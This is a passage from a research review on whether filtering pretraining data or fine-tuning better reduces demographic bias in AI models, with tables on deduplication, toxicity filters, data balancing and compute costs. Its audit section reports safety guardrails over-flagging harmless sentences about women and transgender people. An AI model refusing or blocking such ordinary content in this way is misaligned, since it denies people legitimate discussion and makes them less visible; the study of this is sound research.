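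FairDeDup balances each cluster separately, partly to avoid creating association bias. A program that balanced the whole dataset at once could make up for too few women doctors by keeping more women nurses. The overall number of women would then be balanced, but the link between gender and occupation would be stronger.

The researchers tested how well the models recognised 52 occupations and similar roles in photographs. The table shows the gap between two groups in the proportion of people whose role the model identified correctly, so a smaller gap is better.

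| Groups compared | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, average | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
| Gender, worst role | 0.303 | 0.346 | 0.298 |
| Skin tone, average | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.105 |
| Skin tone, worst role | 0.354 | 0.342 | 0.320 |
| Middle-aged and younger people, average | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Middle-aged and older people, average | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.087 |

Ordinary deduplication with SemDeDup widened both gender gaps but slightly narrowed the average age gaps. FairDeDup did better than SemDeDup on every measure except the gap between middle-aged and younger people, where it did worse than both SemDeDup and the full data. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, was 89.9% with the full data and 89.7% with each smaller dataset, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the changes in bias.

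Most differences in the averages are about 0.01, and the researchers report only one model per dataset, so some may be due to chance. A second test supports the result for gender. When the models searched a collection of faces for matches to captions such as "a photo of a smart person", SemDeDup raised a measure of gender skew from 0.123 to 0.153, while FairDeDup left it nearly unchanged at 0.125.

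FairDeDup can balance groups only within a cluster. If it puts male dancers in one cluster and female dancers in another, it can't make up for a shortage of either. It also relies on an existing CLIP model to classify people by group, so that model's biases affect which images FairDeDup keeps.

### Which people text filters remove

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models. They identified eight strategies for keeping harmful text out of pretraining data, including word lists, toxicity classifiers, lists of blocked websites and classifiers that select high-quality documents. They found that developers have become less open about their methods, and that the reports for GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and several other models don't mention any such filtering.

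The researchers then applied seven filters to five samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each sample had about 103,000 English documents. The researchers found the names of people in the text and looked up their gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. Each sample had about 128,000 mentions of people, and 21.5% of these were of women. The researchers' "post-colonial" category includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

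The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed. The last column shows women's share of the remaining mentions, calculated from those percentages and the original counts.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women | Women's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list, mostly sexual terms | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 21.2% |
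| Hatebase word list, mostly slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| Perspective API, a toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 21.5% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 21.4% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% | 21.4% |
| Quality: similar to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| Quality: similar to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% | 24.7% |

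Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering for harm makes women even more underrepresented. The table supports this, but the effect is small. The Shutterstock list removed mentions of Western women almost twice as often as those of Western men, yet women's overall share fell by only 0.3 percentage points. The table doesn't show a consistent disadvantage by origin, since the Shutterstock list removed mentions of post-colonial people less often than those of Westerners of the same gender.

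The quality filters removed far more text and raised women's share. The researchers give this result less weight because quality filters are a poor way to find harmful text. The filter based on OpenWebText, a collection of pages recommended by Reddit users, removed 45% of all sentences but kept 69% of the sentences that the other filters had flagged. But a model learns from whatever text remains, so developers studying how filtering affects representation should measure the combined effect of all the filters.

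The loss from word lists may be larger in practice, because the researchers measured the removal of single sentences, while developers often remove whole documents. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) lost 21% of C4, a large web corpus, when they removed whole documents using the same list of sexual and offensive terms. The sentence-level study also covers only people with an entry in Wikidata, and misses anyone whom a text describes but doesn't name.

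Filtering out mentions of women doesn't necessarily increase stereotyping. Among Western women in the text that the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common in the original text. Removing these sentences may weaken an association between women and sex. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that such removals aren't necessarily harmful, but they did not train any models to test this. In Trhlik and colleagues' small language model, removing toxic sentences lowered the bias score.

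### An audit of filters and guardrails

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined four pretraining filters alongside three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs for harmful content. If both kinds of system flag the same groups too often, those groups may be scarce in the training data and the finished chatbot may also refuse to discuss them. The table shows the percentage of sentences mentioning each group that each system flagged:

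| System | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list (filter) | 47.3% | 61.4% | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Hatebase word list (filter) | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier (filter) | 23.5% | 25.5% | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT (filter) | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 (guardrail) | 19.4% | 30.1% | 21.5% | 38.1% |
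| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 31.3% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 42.1% | 56.5% | 43.6% | 68.3% |

All three guardrails flagged sentences about women and transgender people more often. Among the filters, only the Shutterstock list showed a clear difference of this kind, so the researchers' claim that all the systems over-flag marginalised groups is too broad.

The rates are so high because the researchers selected the sentences beforehand. They report using 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so the table doesn't show how often the systems would flag ordinary text about women. In such a set, a higher rate for the Shutterstock list may only mean that sentences about women contain sexual words where sentences about men contain other kinds of flagged language. The published rates also don't quite fit this description, because the four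 filter rates for men add up to 77%, and they would add up to at least 100% if every sentence had been flagged by at least one filter.

The largest difference was for Central America. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences that mentioned the region, compared with 26.2% for the other regions combined. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of the Central America sentences, while Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1%. The rates near 100% could come from a few websites with repetitive sexual content. The statistical tests would not detect this because they treat every sentence as independent.

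Two linguistics students also judged 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those that a guardrail had flagged. One sentence that Dolma's classifier flagged explained how doctors scrape and examine a wart. These percentages probably overstate the error rate in normal use, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students agreed with each other only moderately (kappa of 0.46). Some of the disagreement is about values. The students would have removed 41 sentences for presenting sex workers as commodities, but kept 22 others because removing them would make sex workers less visible.

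### Does a model need to see biased text?

In *Filtering vs finetuning*, Wu defends keeping racist text in the pretraining data by comparing training a model to raising an anti-racist child. The child needs to learn about racism and how to oppose it, which parents can't teach by hiding that racism exists. A filtered model may still write an essay defending a racist claim if a user asks for one, whereas fine-tuning can teach the model to argue against the claim.

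Wu predicted that fine-tuning would need less data as models improved. But fine-tuning requires good examples, often from people, and decisions about how the model should behave. Wu thought that filtering avoids these decisions without settling them. Wu's post contains no experiments, and Wu had no strong opinion about which method developers should use in 2021.

Later experiments have tested parts of the argument using toxic language and medical knowledge, but none measured whether training on more stereotypes during pretraining makes a model easier to fine-tune against stereotyping.

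#### Less toxic text in pretraining

Longpre and colleagues pretrained 28 language models with 1.5 billion parameters each, on different versions of two corpora. For one set of models, they scored every document with Perspective API and removed those above a chosen threshold. They then measured how often each model wrote toxic text and, after fine-tuning it on labelled examples, how well it recognised toxic text. The results for C4 show the change relative to a model pretrained on all the data:

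| Data kept | Toxic output | Recognition of toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% (least toxic documents removed) | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| 95% (most toxic documents removed) | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

Filtering reduced toxic output much more than it reduced the other abilities. The loss in recognition still supports Wu, because every model had the same fine-tuning before the test, and this did not fully replace what the filtered models had missed in pretraining. The smaller amount of data is unlikely to fully explain the loss, since recognition improved when a quality filter removed more than half of C4 instead.

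The study's closest measure of demographic bias is the rate of toxic continuations after prompts about gender, race and religion. The strictest toxicity filter lowered this rate from 3.9% to 1.2%, but the rate includes only abusive language, not politely worded stereotypes.

Recognising toxic text is different from learning not to write it. The researchers did not test whether filtering the pretraining data made the models harder to train to behave well.

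#### Llama 2's unfiltered corpus

Meta did not filter toxic text out of the pretraining data for its Llama 2 models. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that leaving the text in makes the model more useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, avoids accidentally erasing demographic groups, and lets the chat version learn safe behaviour from fewer examples. The third reason matters most for the choice between pretraining and fine-tuning, but Meta did not compare Llama 2 with a version pretrained on filtered data.

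There was also little toxic text to remove. A classifier rated only about 0.2% of the documents as more likely toxic than not. The unfiltered corpus was still unbalanced by gender. Among documents with gendered pronouns, 51% contained "he" or a related word, and 28% contained "she" or a related word.

#### More toxic text in pretraining

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested the idea directly by adding toxic text. Their explanation concerns how a model represents concepts. A model can represent a concept as a direction in its activations, but it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. The researchers measure the overlap, or entanglement, of a concept i as

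Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of | vᵢ · vⱼ |

where each v is a direction of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means that the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it lies along the same line as another. If toxicity is heavily entangled with some harmless concept, suppressing one also suppresses the other.

In a toy model that had to fit 12 features into 4 dimensions, the average entanglement couldn't be lower than 0.43, and for common features it was about 0.8. A rare feature started out more entangled than the others, but its entanglement fell towards theirs as the researchers added more examples of it. They expected toxicity to behave the same way in a real language model.

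To test this, they pretrained versions of Olmo 1B on a fixed amount of C4 plus text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts some of a model's activations away from the toxic direction as it generates text. The table compares models pretrained with 0% and 10% 4chan text on two sets of prompts. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is less toxic.

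| Method after pretraining | ToxiGen, 0% 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, 0% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

The 4chan text made the base model more toxic, but after every later method it was less toxic than the model pretrained on C4 alone. The difference was about 2 points with supervised fine-tuning and 11 to 17 points with DPO. After DPO, the two models had nearly the same loss on ordinary text (2.71 and 2.73), so the extra 4chan text did little damage to general language ability. Raising the share of 4chan text above 10% to 15% generally made the results worse again.

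The experiment didn't control for the fact that adding 4chan text also gave the models more text in total, and a different kind of writing from the web pages in C4. Adding the same number of harmless forum posts instead would show how much of the benefit came from toxicity. The amount of toxic text was also much larger than in a typical corpus, so the result doesn't show that keeping Llama 2's 0.2% made much difference. Li and colleagues say that developers should find the right proportion of toxic text by experiment.

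The argument may not apply to stereotypes, because it depends on the unwanted material being rare. C4 has little toxic text, so a model trained on it may represent toxicity poorly. But ordinary text often ties occupations to one gender, as Thaler and colleagues found in Dolma. A model therefore has many chances to learn such patterns, even after a filter removes the most openly sexist documents, and adding more stereotyped text would probably teach it little more.

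#### Removing a whole subject

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that a model can sometimes learn to respond properly to a subject that its developers removed from pretraining. They chose medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. One approach removed whole documents about medicine, another hid only the medical tokens, and a third let the model read the medical tokens but not learn to predict them.

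Hiding tokens worked best at reducing medical skill. The largest model trained this way used about 7,000 times as much computing power as an unfiltered model would need to reach the same level of medical skill. With document filtering, it used about 30 times as much. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored near chance, while their performance on subjects unrelated to biology and medicine did not noticeably fall.

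The researchers then fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with hidden tokens refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it rarely refused ordinary questions. This is contrary to Wu's argument, which suggests that a model with no medical knowledge would be harder to train this way. The model whose medical tokens were visible but excluded from prediction refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions, as Wu would expect.

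Rathi and Radford think their result is consistent with the experiments on toxicity. To refuse health questions, a model only has to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. Toxic text mostly uses familiar words in a harmful way, so a model needs some knowledge of toxicity to recognise it. A further test supports this explanation: the filtered models could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well as the unfiltered model, but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease.

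Demographic bias resembles toxicity more than medicine in this respect. The words in "the nurse said she was tired" are all common, and the sentence is harmless on its own. A stereotype comes from how often such words occur together, so a filter can't remove it by excluding a separate vocabulary. Refusing to answer is the wrong goal, since users need a model that can write about nurses without assuming that they are women. The researchers expect their results to extend to filtering for a model's general character, but they did not test this, and their own explanation is a reason to doubt that the results extend to stereotypes.

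Hiding individual tokens could reduce the side effects of ordinary content filters. If a page about a woman's career contains one abusive comment, a document filter removes the whole page, whereas a token filter could hide only the comment. Nobody has yet shown that this preserves the balance between groups.

In the same study, keeping medical knowledge out of a model during pretraining was harder to reverse than removing it afterwards. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the largest models on medical text, the model with hidden tokens needed 13 times as much text to regain normal performance as a model that had learned medicine and then gone through unlearning, a kind of fine-tuning meant to erase knowledge. A correction for gender bias may be less durable, since ordinary fine-tuning data can bring the bias back, as in Steed and colleagues' experiments.

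## Which stage does better when both are tested in the same study?

Most research on bias tests one stage of training at a time, but two studies trained models on the same kinds of debiased data at different stages. In image-text models, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that a final phase of training on balanced data reduces representation bias, while association bias depends on the total time a model trains on such data. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Zheng, Guerrerio and colleagues (2026) found that training small language models on debiased text at either stage could worsen stereotypes about other groups. Only weak evidence supports the claim that filtering pretraining data has fewer side effects than fine-tuning.

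### Balanced data at the start or end of training

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues worked with WebLI, a very large collection of web images and captions. To balance it, they wrote an algorithm called M4 (multi-modal moment matching), which gives each image-caption pair a weight q between 0 and 1. The weight is the probability of keeping that pair. With the symbols from the first section, the weights have to meet two conditions for every group k and role r:

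Representation: | E[q × (sₖ − πₖ)] | ≤ ε₁

Association: | E[q × (sₖ − πₖ) × yᵣ] | ≤ ε₂

The tolerances ε₁ and ε₂ are small. Suppose every image shows one person and the target is half women. Each image of a woman then adds 0.5q to the sum, and each image of a man subtracts 0.5q. The representation condition makes these amounts cancel across the whole dataset, while the association condition makes them cancel within each occupation, such as doctors or nurses.

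The first section's example had 600 men, 120 of them doctors, and 400 women, 20 of them doctors. If we keep all the women, one in six of the male doctors and 79% of the other men, the set has 400 people of each gender, with 20 doctors in each group. Both biases are then zero, but the set has lost 200 images and the share of doctors has fallen from 14% to 5%. On WebLI, M4 removed about 10% of the pairs.

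The researchers then trained CLIP models on one billion pairs each. They trained some models on only the original data or only the balanced data, and switched others between the two after 10% or 90% of training. They used three random seeds for each setup and trained more than 150 models in total.

To measure representation bias, they asked each model to choose between "man" and "woman" for about 8,000 ImageNet pictures, most of which show no people. For a picture of a teapot, say, an unbiased model should give each word the same probability. To measure association bias, they compared how readily the model assigned each occupation to photographs of men and of women. They present the results as graphs, so this table gives only the direction:

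| Order of the data | Share of training on balanced data | Representation bias | Association bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 0% | High | High |
| Balanced, then original | 10% | High | Slightly lower |
| Original, then balanced | 10% | Low | Slightly lower |
| Balanced, then original | 90% | High | Lower |
| Original, then balanced | 90% | Low | Lower |
| Balanced only | 100% | Low | Lowest |

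Representation bias depended mostly on the last data the model saw, even when that data was only 10% of training. Association bias changed gradually with the total amount of balanced data, whether it came first or last.

One possible explanation is that a general lean towards men is a single default, which a model can shift quickly, whereas association bias is many separate links between occupations and genders. Olmo 3 showed a similar difference during post-training, when its stories included more women but kept their occupational stereotypes.

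### What the timing means for fine-tuning

For representation bias, these results favour fine-tuning. They are also evidence against relying on pretraining alone, because training on 100 million ordinary pairs at the end largely undid the effect of training on 900 million balanced ones. A developer who balances the pretraining data could therefore bring the bias back by fine-tuning on unbalanced data.

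For association bias, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend balancing the data from the start, because fine-tuning is less effective. But a final phase on balanced data reduced this bias about as much as an equally long phase at the start, so the advantage of pretraining in this experiment is that it lasts longer.

The final phase was also much larger than most fine-tuning and closer in size to mid-training. It used 100 million image-caption pairs, ten percent of the training, while Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned their classifiers on about a thousand images. The experiment doesn't show whether a few thousand balanced pairs would correct even representation bias.

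The study also tested only one kind of fine-tuning, in which the model continues its ordinary training on better data. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned an image generator with a loss that penalised an unbalanced mix of people for each occupation, which greatly reduced the gender gaps. Association bias may therefore have fallen slowly because the study relied on balanced data, not because of a limit of fine-tuning in general.

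### Proxy variables and model quality

A model may still link pilots with men after M4 has removed that link from the data, because it could learn that cockpits look like machines and that machines usually appear with men. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore made a second balanced dataset, in which they also removed the links between gender and 42 proxies suggested by a language model, such as tools, briefcases and cars.

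Adding the proxies helped reduce representation bias, but it left association bias higher than balancing gender and occupation alone did. The researchers think this is because M4 can't meet all the conditions at once, so the extra ones weaken the correction for occupations. They also warn that balancing an incomplete list of proxies can strengthen the dependence it is meant to remove. A developer who cares most about occupations may do better to target only those.

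Models trained on balanced data could still recognize gender. They did not differ significantly from models trained on the original data when labeling photographs as showing a man or a woman. This matters because a model that can't tell a mother from a father would get a low bias score but be less useful.

Balancing the data improved the models' average accuracy at classifying images but reduced their accuracy at matching images with captions. This happened because balancing left fewer people in the data. M4 removed about a quarter of the "adult" labels that an object detector found in the images. Few images in the ImageNet classification test show people, but about 40% of the images in the COCO matching test have captions that mention people. Removing images of people at random, without balancing anything, produced the same pattern.

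This side effect comes from deleting examples. When the researchers instead kept the images and replaced caption words such as "she" with neutral ones such as "the person", quality changed little.

They also trained two SigLIP models, a newer relative of CLIP, on 10 billion pairs each. This time they first discarded pairs whose captions fitted the image poorly. One model used balanced data, including the proxies, throughout training:

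| Test | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Worst association bias, FairFace (lower is better) | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| Worst association bias, UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| Worst association bias, MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |
| ImageNet classification | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| COCO, finding the caption for an image | 86.0% | 87.1% |
| COCO, finding the image for a caption | 73.4% | 73.7% |

The bias test shows the model one man and one woman and asks it to pick which is, for example, the nurse. The score is the difference, in percentage points, between how often it picks each gender for the most skewed occupation. A score of 38.8 corresponds to a split of about 69 to 31, and 29.9 to about 65 to 35. Balancing the data throughout pretraining did not reduce quality here, but most of the worst association remained.

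*SigLIP 2* (2025) describes a later version of SigLIP trained on debiased data. Representation bias fell from 35.5 to 7.3 in a large model and from 35.6 to 19.4 in a smaller one at the same image resolution. The new version also changed other parts of the training, so debiasing may not explain the whole drop. The drop does not show an advantage over fine-tuning, because a final phase of training on balanced data can correct representation bias too.

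None of these models generates images. Using the text encoder from a balanced CLIP might reduce bias in an image generator, but Alabdulmohsin and colleagues did not test this.

### Debiased Wikipedia text at two stages

Zheng and colleagues compared the stages in two small language models: TinyBERT, which has 14 million parameters and fills in masked words, and GPT-2, which has 124 million and writes from left to right. They edited English Wikipedia in three ways:

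- They removed sentences that a classifier flagged as stereotypes about a target group.
- They removed every sentence that mentioned the target group.
- They swapped references to groups in the same category, such as "female" and "male".

The target groups were women, men, Black people, white people, Christians and Muslims. The researchers used each edited corpus both to pretrain models from scratch and to train existing models further, and they repeated the experiments with 5% of the text. They call the later stage "post-training", but "further training" is clearer because it only means more training on Wikipedia text, without instruction tuning or human feedback.

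They measured StereoSet scores, where 50 is neutral, for all six groups and compared each model with a baseline for the same stage. The next table summarises their results for the full corpus. For the target groups, it shows the average number of points by which a score moved closer to 50. For the other groups, it shows how many of 72 scores moved closer to 50 and how many moved further away; the rest did not change.

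| | TinyBERT, pretraining | TinyBERT, further training | GPT-2, pretraining | GPT-2, further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target group, stereotypes removed | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Target group, all mentions removed | 2.6 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Target group, references swapped | 3.7 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Other groups, scores closer to 50 | 44 | 51 | 50 | 21 |
| Other groups, scores further from 50 | 27 | 20 | 21 | 39 |
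| Average size of the moves away from 50 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

#### Effects on the target group

Zheng and colleagues write that further training generally reduced the target stereotype more than pretraining did. Their TinyBERT scores support this in 12 of 18 cases, though pretraining produced a slightly larger average reduction. For GPT-2, further training did better in only 3 of 18 cases.

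The type of edit may explain part of the difference. Removing sentences gives a finished model nothing that contradicts the stereotypes it has already learned. In GPT-2, the two kinds of removal were about six times as effective in pretraining as in further training. Swapping references provides contrary examples, and the two stages were much closer in effectiveness when this was done. TinyBERT doesn't show the same pattern, possibly because the released version had also been trained on Wikipedia, which made the new text more like its original training data.

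The comparison is also less exact because the two baselines differ. The GPT-2 baseline for pretraining was weaker at language modelling than the baseline for further training (a score of 83.3 versus 90.4) and less biased (an overall stereotype score of 55.6 versus 59.6).

Further training worked better when there was little text. Pretraining GPT-2 on 5% of Wikipedia failed to converge. Further training on the same 5% moved the target group's score closer to neutral in all 18 cases, by an average of 1.0 point. The average was 0.7 points with the full corpus.

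#### Effects on other groups

Both stages changed the scores for groups that the researchers had not targeted. When they pretrained TinyBERT without stereotypes about men, its score for Black people rose from 53.2 to 56.5. When they removed all mentions of white people before further training, the score for Christians rose from 56.5 to 63.7. Pretraining without stereotypes about men also changed individual answers, with TinyBERT now preferring "racist" to "inclusive" in the sentence "Todd was white and ___".

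The effects were often asymmetric. In GPT-2, pretraining without stereotypes about women slightly raised the score for men, from 57.0 to 57.8, but pretraining without those about men lowered the score for women. Zheng and colleagues argue that changes in the amount of stereotyped text about each group can't fully explain such results. They also examined how much each input word influenced the models' internal representations through attention, the mechanism that passes information between words. This influence differed little between the debiased models and their baselines, so it didn't explain the side effects either.

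Neither stage was consistently safer. In GPT-2, pretraining worsened fewer of the other groups' scores than further training did, but those scores worsened by slightly more. In TinyBERT, further training worsened fewer scores. In three of the four columns, more of the other groups' scores improved than got worse.

Chance could also produce many of these shifts. The researchers used a single random seed, and the average harmful shift was only 0.6 to 1.3 points. Among the ten Pythia models that differed only in their seed, overall StereoSet scores varied by 2.9 points, and scores for a single group could vary more because they are based on fewer test items. In the GPT-2 models with further training, the score for Christians mostly moves in steps of about 1.2 points, which suggests that a single test item can shift it by that much. Random variation would also produce unpredictable changes across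 groups, edits and stages, so repeated runs are needed to show which side effects are real.

Results on the second benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, don't confirm all the benefits. TinyBERT's overall score moved further from 50 in 27 of the 30 models trained on the full edited corpus, mostly because of the religion items. But all these comparisons, including those for models pretrained from scratch, use the same baseline, so the new training run may have caused the change rather than the edits. On StereoSet, two different edits about Muslims have identical scores for every group in TinyBERT after further training, which is probably a copying error.

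#### The test on Llama 2

Zheng and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 further on Wikipedia text from which they had removed all mentions of women:

| StereoSet score (50 is neutral) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 70.72 | 66.30 |
| Men | 65.48 | 65.01 |
| Black people | 64.14 | 65.43 |
| White people | 67.70 | 65.12 |
| Christians | 69.75 | 71.03 |
| Muslims | 59.50 | 55.50 |

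The score for women improved by 4.4 points, while the scores for Black people and Christians each worsened by about 1.3. The researchers take the worsened scores as evidence that side effects persist in larger models. But the score for Muslims improved by 4.0 points, even though the edit had nothing to do with religion. Further training on Wikipedia may have changed all the scores, whatever was removed from it. The experiment had only one run and no reported control with unedited Wikipedia text, so it can't separate the effect of the edit from the effect of further training. It also didn't include a pretraining version for comparison.

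### Does filtering pretraining data have fewer side effects?

The GPT-2 results provide the most direct evidence that pretraining does better. Pretraining on edited text had a larger effect on the target stereotype than further training did, and it worsened 21 of the other groups' scores, while further training worsened 39. The TinyBERT results suggest that further training does better.

Webster and colleagues found that a model pretrained from scratch on both original and gender-swapped sentences was less likely to reverse the link between gender and occupation than a model trained further on the swapped sentences alone. However, the two experiments differed in data as well as timing.

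Their experiment on names suggests that the data mattered more. They trained the released BERT for another 100,000 steps on a mixture of original and swapped sentences. This reduced gender associations on a measure that counts them in either direction, so it would also have picked up any reversed ones. A late correction therefore doesn't have to overcorrect if the data are balanced.

There is somewhat better evidence that correcting bias during pretraining does less harm to general ability than correcting it later. In Qian and colleagues' experiments, rewriting the fine-tuning data slightly lowered accuracy, while rewriting the pretraining data did not. In Trhlik and colleagues' experiments, pretraining on rewritten text improved performance, while most later corrections lowered it. A fine-tuning loss designed to neutralise stereotypes about pronouns reduced bias but caused the largest drop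 in accuracy.

Trhlik and colleagues did not design these tests to compare the stages directly. They pretrained largely on simple language but used Wikipedia for the later corrections, so some of the lost performance may come from that change. Their bias score also averages over all groups, so it can't show whether an improvement for one group came with more stereotyping of another.

These pretraining results come mostly from rewriting text, and filtering has drawbacks. Filtering made Longpre and colleagues' models worse at recognising toxicity and OpenAI's image generator more biased, and Li and colleagues found that toxic text in pretraining helped later detoxification. None of this work tested a filter for stereotypes, though.

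Claims that pretraining filters are more harmful can be weak too. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) states that removing toxic text from training data marginalises minority dialects and mentions of minority identities. It cites two studies for this, but in one of them Xu and colleagues tested only methods applied after pretraining.

A more precise filter could reduce the damage. Rathi and Radford found that hiding individual medical tokens during pretraining did less harm to other abilities than removing whole documents, for the same loss of medical skill. But this result compares two pretraining filters, not pretraining and fine-tuning.

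## What does each kind of intervention cost?

Fine-tuning a finished model against bias costs far less than pretraining it again. But if a developer is going to pretrain a model anyway, filtering the data adds only roughly 1% to the computing. The developer also has to pay for collecting and labelling data and for evaluating the model, and the model may lose some quality.

### An estimate of the computing

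A common rule for language models is

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameters should change. A classifier that only reads text needs only the first two. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured 8.32 operations rather than six, mainly because they repeated some calculations to save memory.

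The table applies the rule to a model with 7 billion parameters and a corpus of 4 trillion tokens. The rewriting rows count each token twice because the rewriting model reads the old text and writes the new text.

| Step | Operations | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1.7 × 10²³ | – |
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ | 1/400,000 |
| Scoring the corpus with a 100-million-parameter classifier | 8 × 10²⁰ | 0.5% |
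| Rewriting the corpus with a 400-million-parameter model | 6.4 × 10²¹ | 4% |
| Rewriting 3.4% of the corpus with a 70-billion-parameter model | 3.8 × 10²² | 23% |
| Training on 59% more text | 9.9 × 10²² | 59% |
| Rewriting the whole corpus with a 70-billion-parameter model | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 7 times as much |

A developer that retrains a model only to reduce bias pays the cost in the first row as well as the cost of the treatment. If the run was going to happen anyway, the treatment is the only added cost, and it depends heavily on the method. Qian and colleagues' perturber has about 400 million parameters, so running it over a whole corpus is affordable. Trhlik and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model to reword only the toxic 3.4% of sentences. This was practical for their small corpus, but it would add almost a quarter to the cost of the larger run.

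Gender swapping enlarged the same corpus by 59%, but Trhlik and colleagues avoided the extra computation by keeping the number of training steps fixed.

### Measured costs

Published figures are usually in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour), and they are only roughly comparable because processors differ in speed. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports figures for each stage of training a language model, and *Gaperon* (2025) reports the computing time used to score web pages for quality. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats. Two other studies used LoRA to fine-tune language models against bias. Menke and Hagendorff (2025), in *PRIDE*, used news about LGBTQIA+ people, and *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025) used 750 balanced sentences about occupations.

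| Work | GPU-hours | Processor |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining *EngGPT2* | 235,000 | A100 |
| All post-training of *EngGPT2* | 4,000 | A100 |
| Pretraining BERT | Over 500 | Not stated |
| Pretraining the small stand-in for BERT | About 30 | Not stated |
| Filtering 550 billion tokens (O'Brien and colleagues) | 2,880 | H100 |
| Scoring 6.5 billion documents (*Gaperon*) | 2,800 | MI250 |
| Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on news (Menke and Hagendorff) | 100 | A100 |
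| Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 750 sentences | 3 | A6000 |

At the €2 per GPU-hour that *EngGPT2* assumes, pretraining that model cost about €470,000, and a fine-tune like Menke and Hagendorff's would cost about €200. The ratio is more than 2,000, far below the 400,000 in the estimate, partly because Menke and Hagendorff trained on 3.1 million sentences, much more than the estimate's 10 million tokens, and partly because small runs use hardware inefficiently. When they trained ten soft tokens instead of using LoRA, the trained parameters fell from 0.04% of the model to 0.0005%, but the run still took about 25 hours on four processors because preparing and loading the text took most of the time.

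#### The added cost of treating the data

O'Brien and colleagues' filter added 0.83% to the operations needed for training. About 70% of these added operations went into building the classifier, mostly into having a 70-billion-parameter model write and label examples. Running the filter took little compute because a keyword list cleared about 92% of the documents, so the classifier ran only on the rest.

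A filter for stereotypes couldn't rely on this shortcut, since words such as "she" and "nurse" are so common. If the classifier had to read every document, the compute needed to run it would rise from about 0.25% of training compute to about 3%, which is still small, assuming the cleared documents are as long as the others.

Counting operations also understates how long filtering takes. The filtering took 1.5 days on 80 GPUs, or about 2,900 GPU-hours. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B at 7,700 tokens per second per GPU, and at that speed a pretraining run on 550 billion tokens takes about 20,000 GPU-hours. The filtering therefore took up about a seventh as many GPU-hours as training would have. It may take longer than its operation count suggests partly because keyword searches run on CPUs while the GPUs sit idle.

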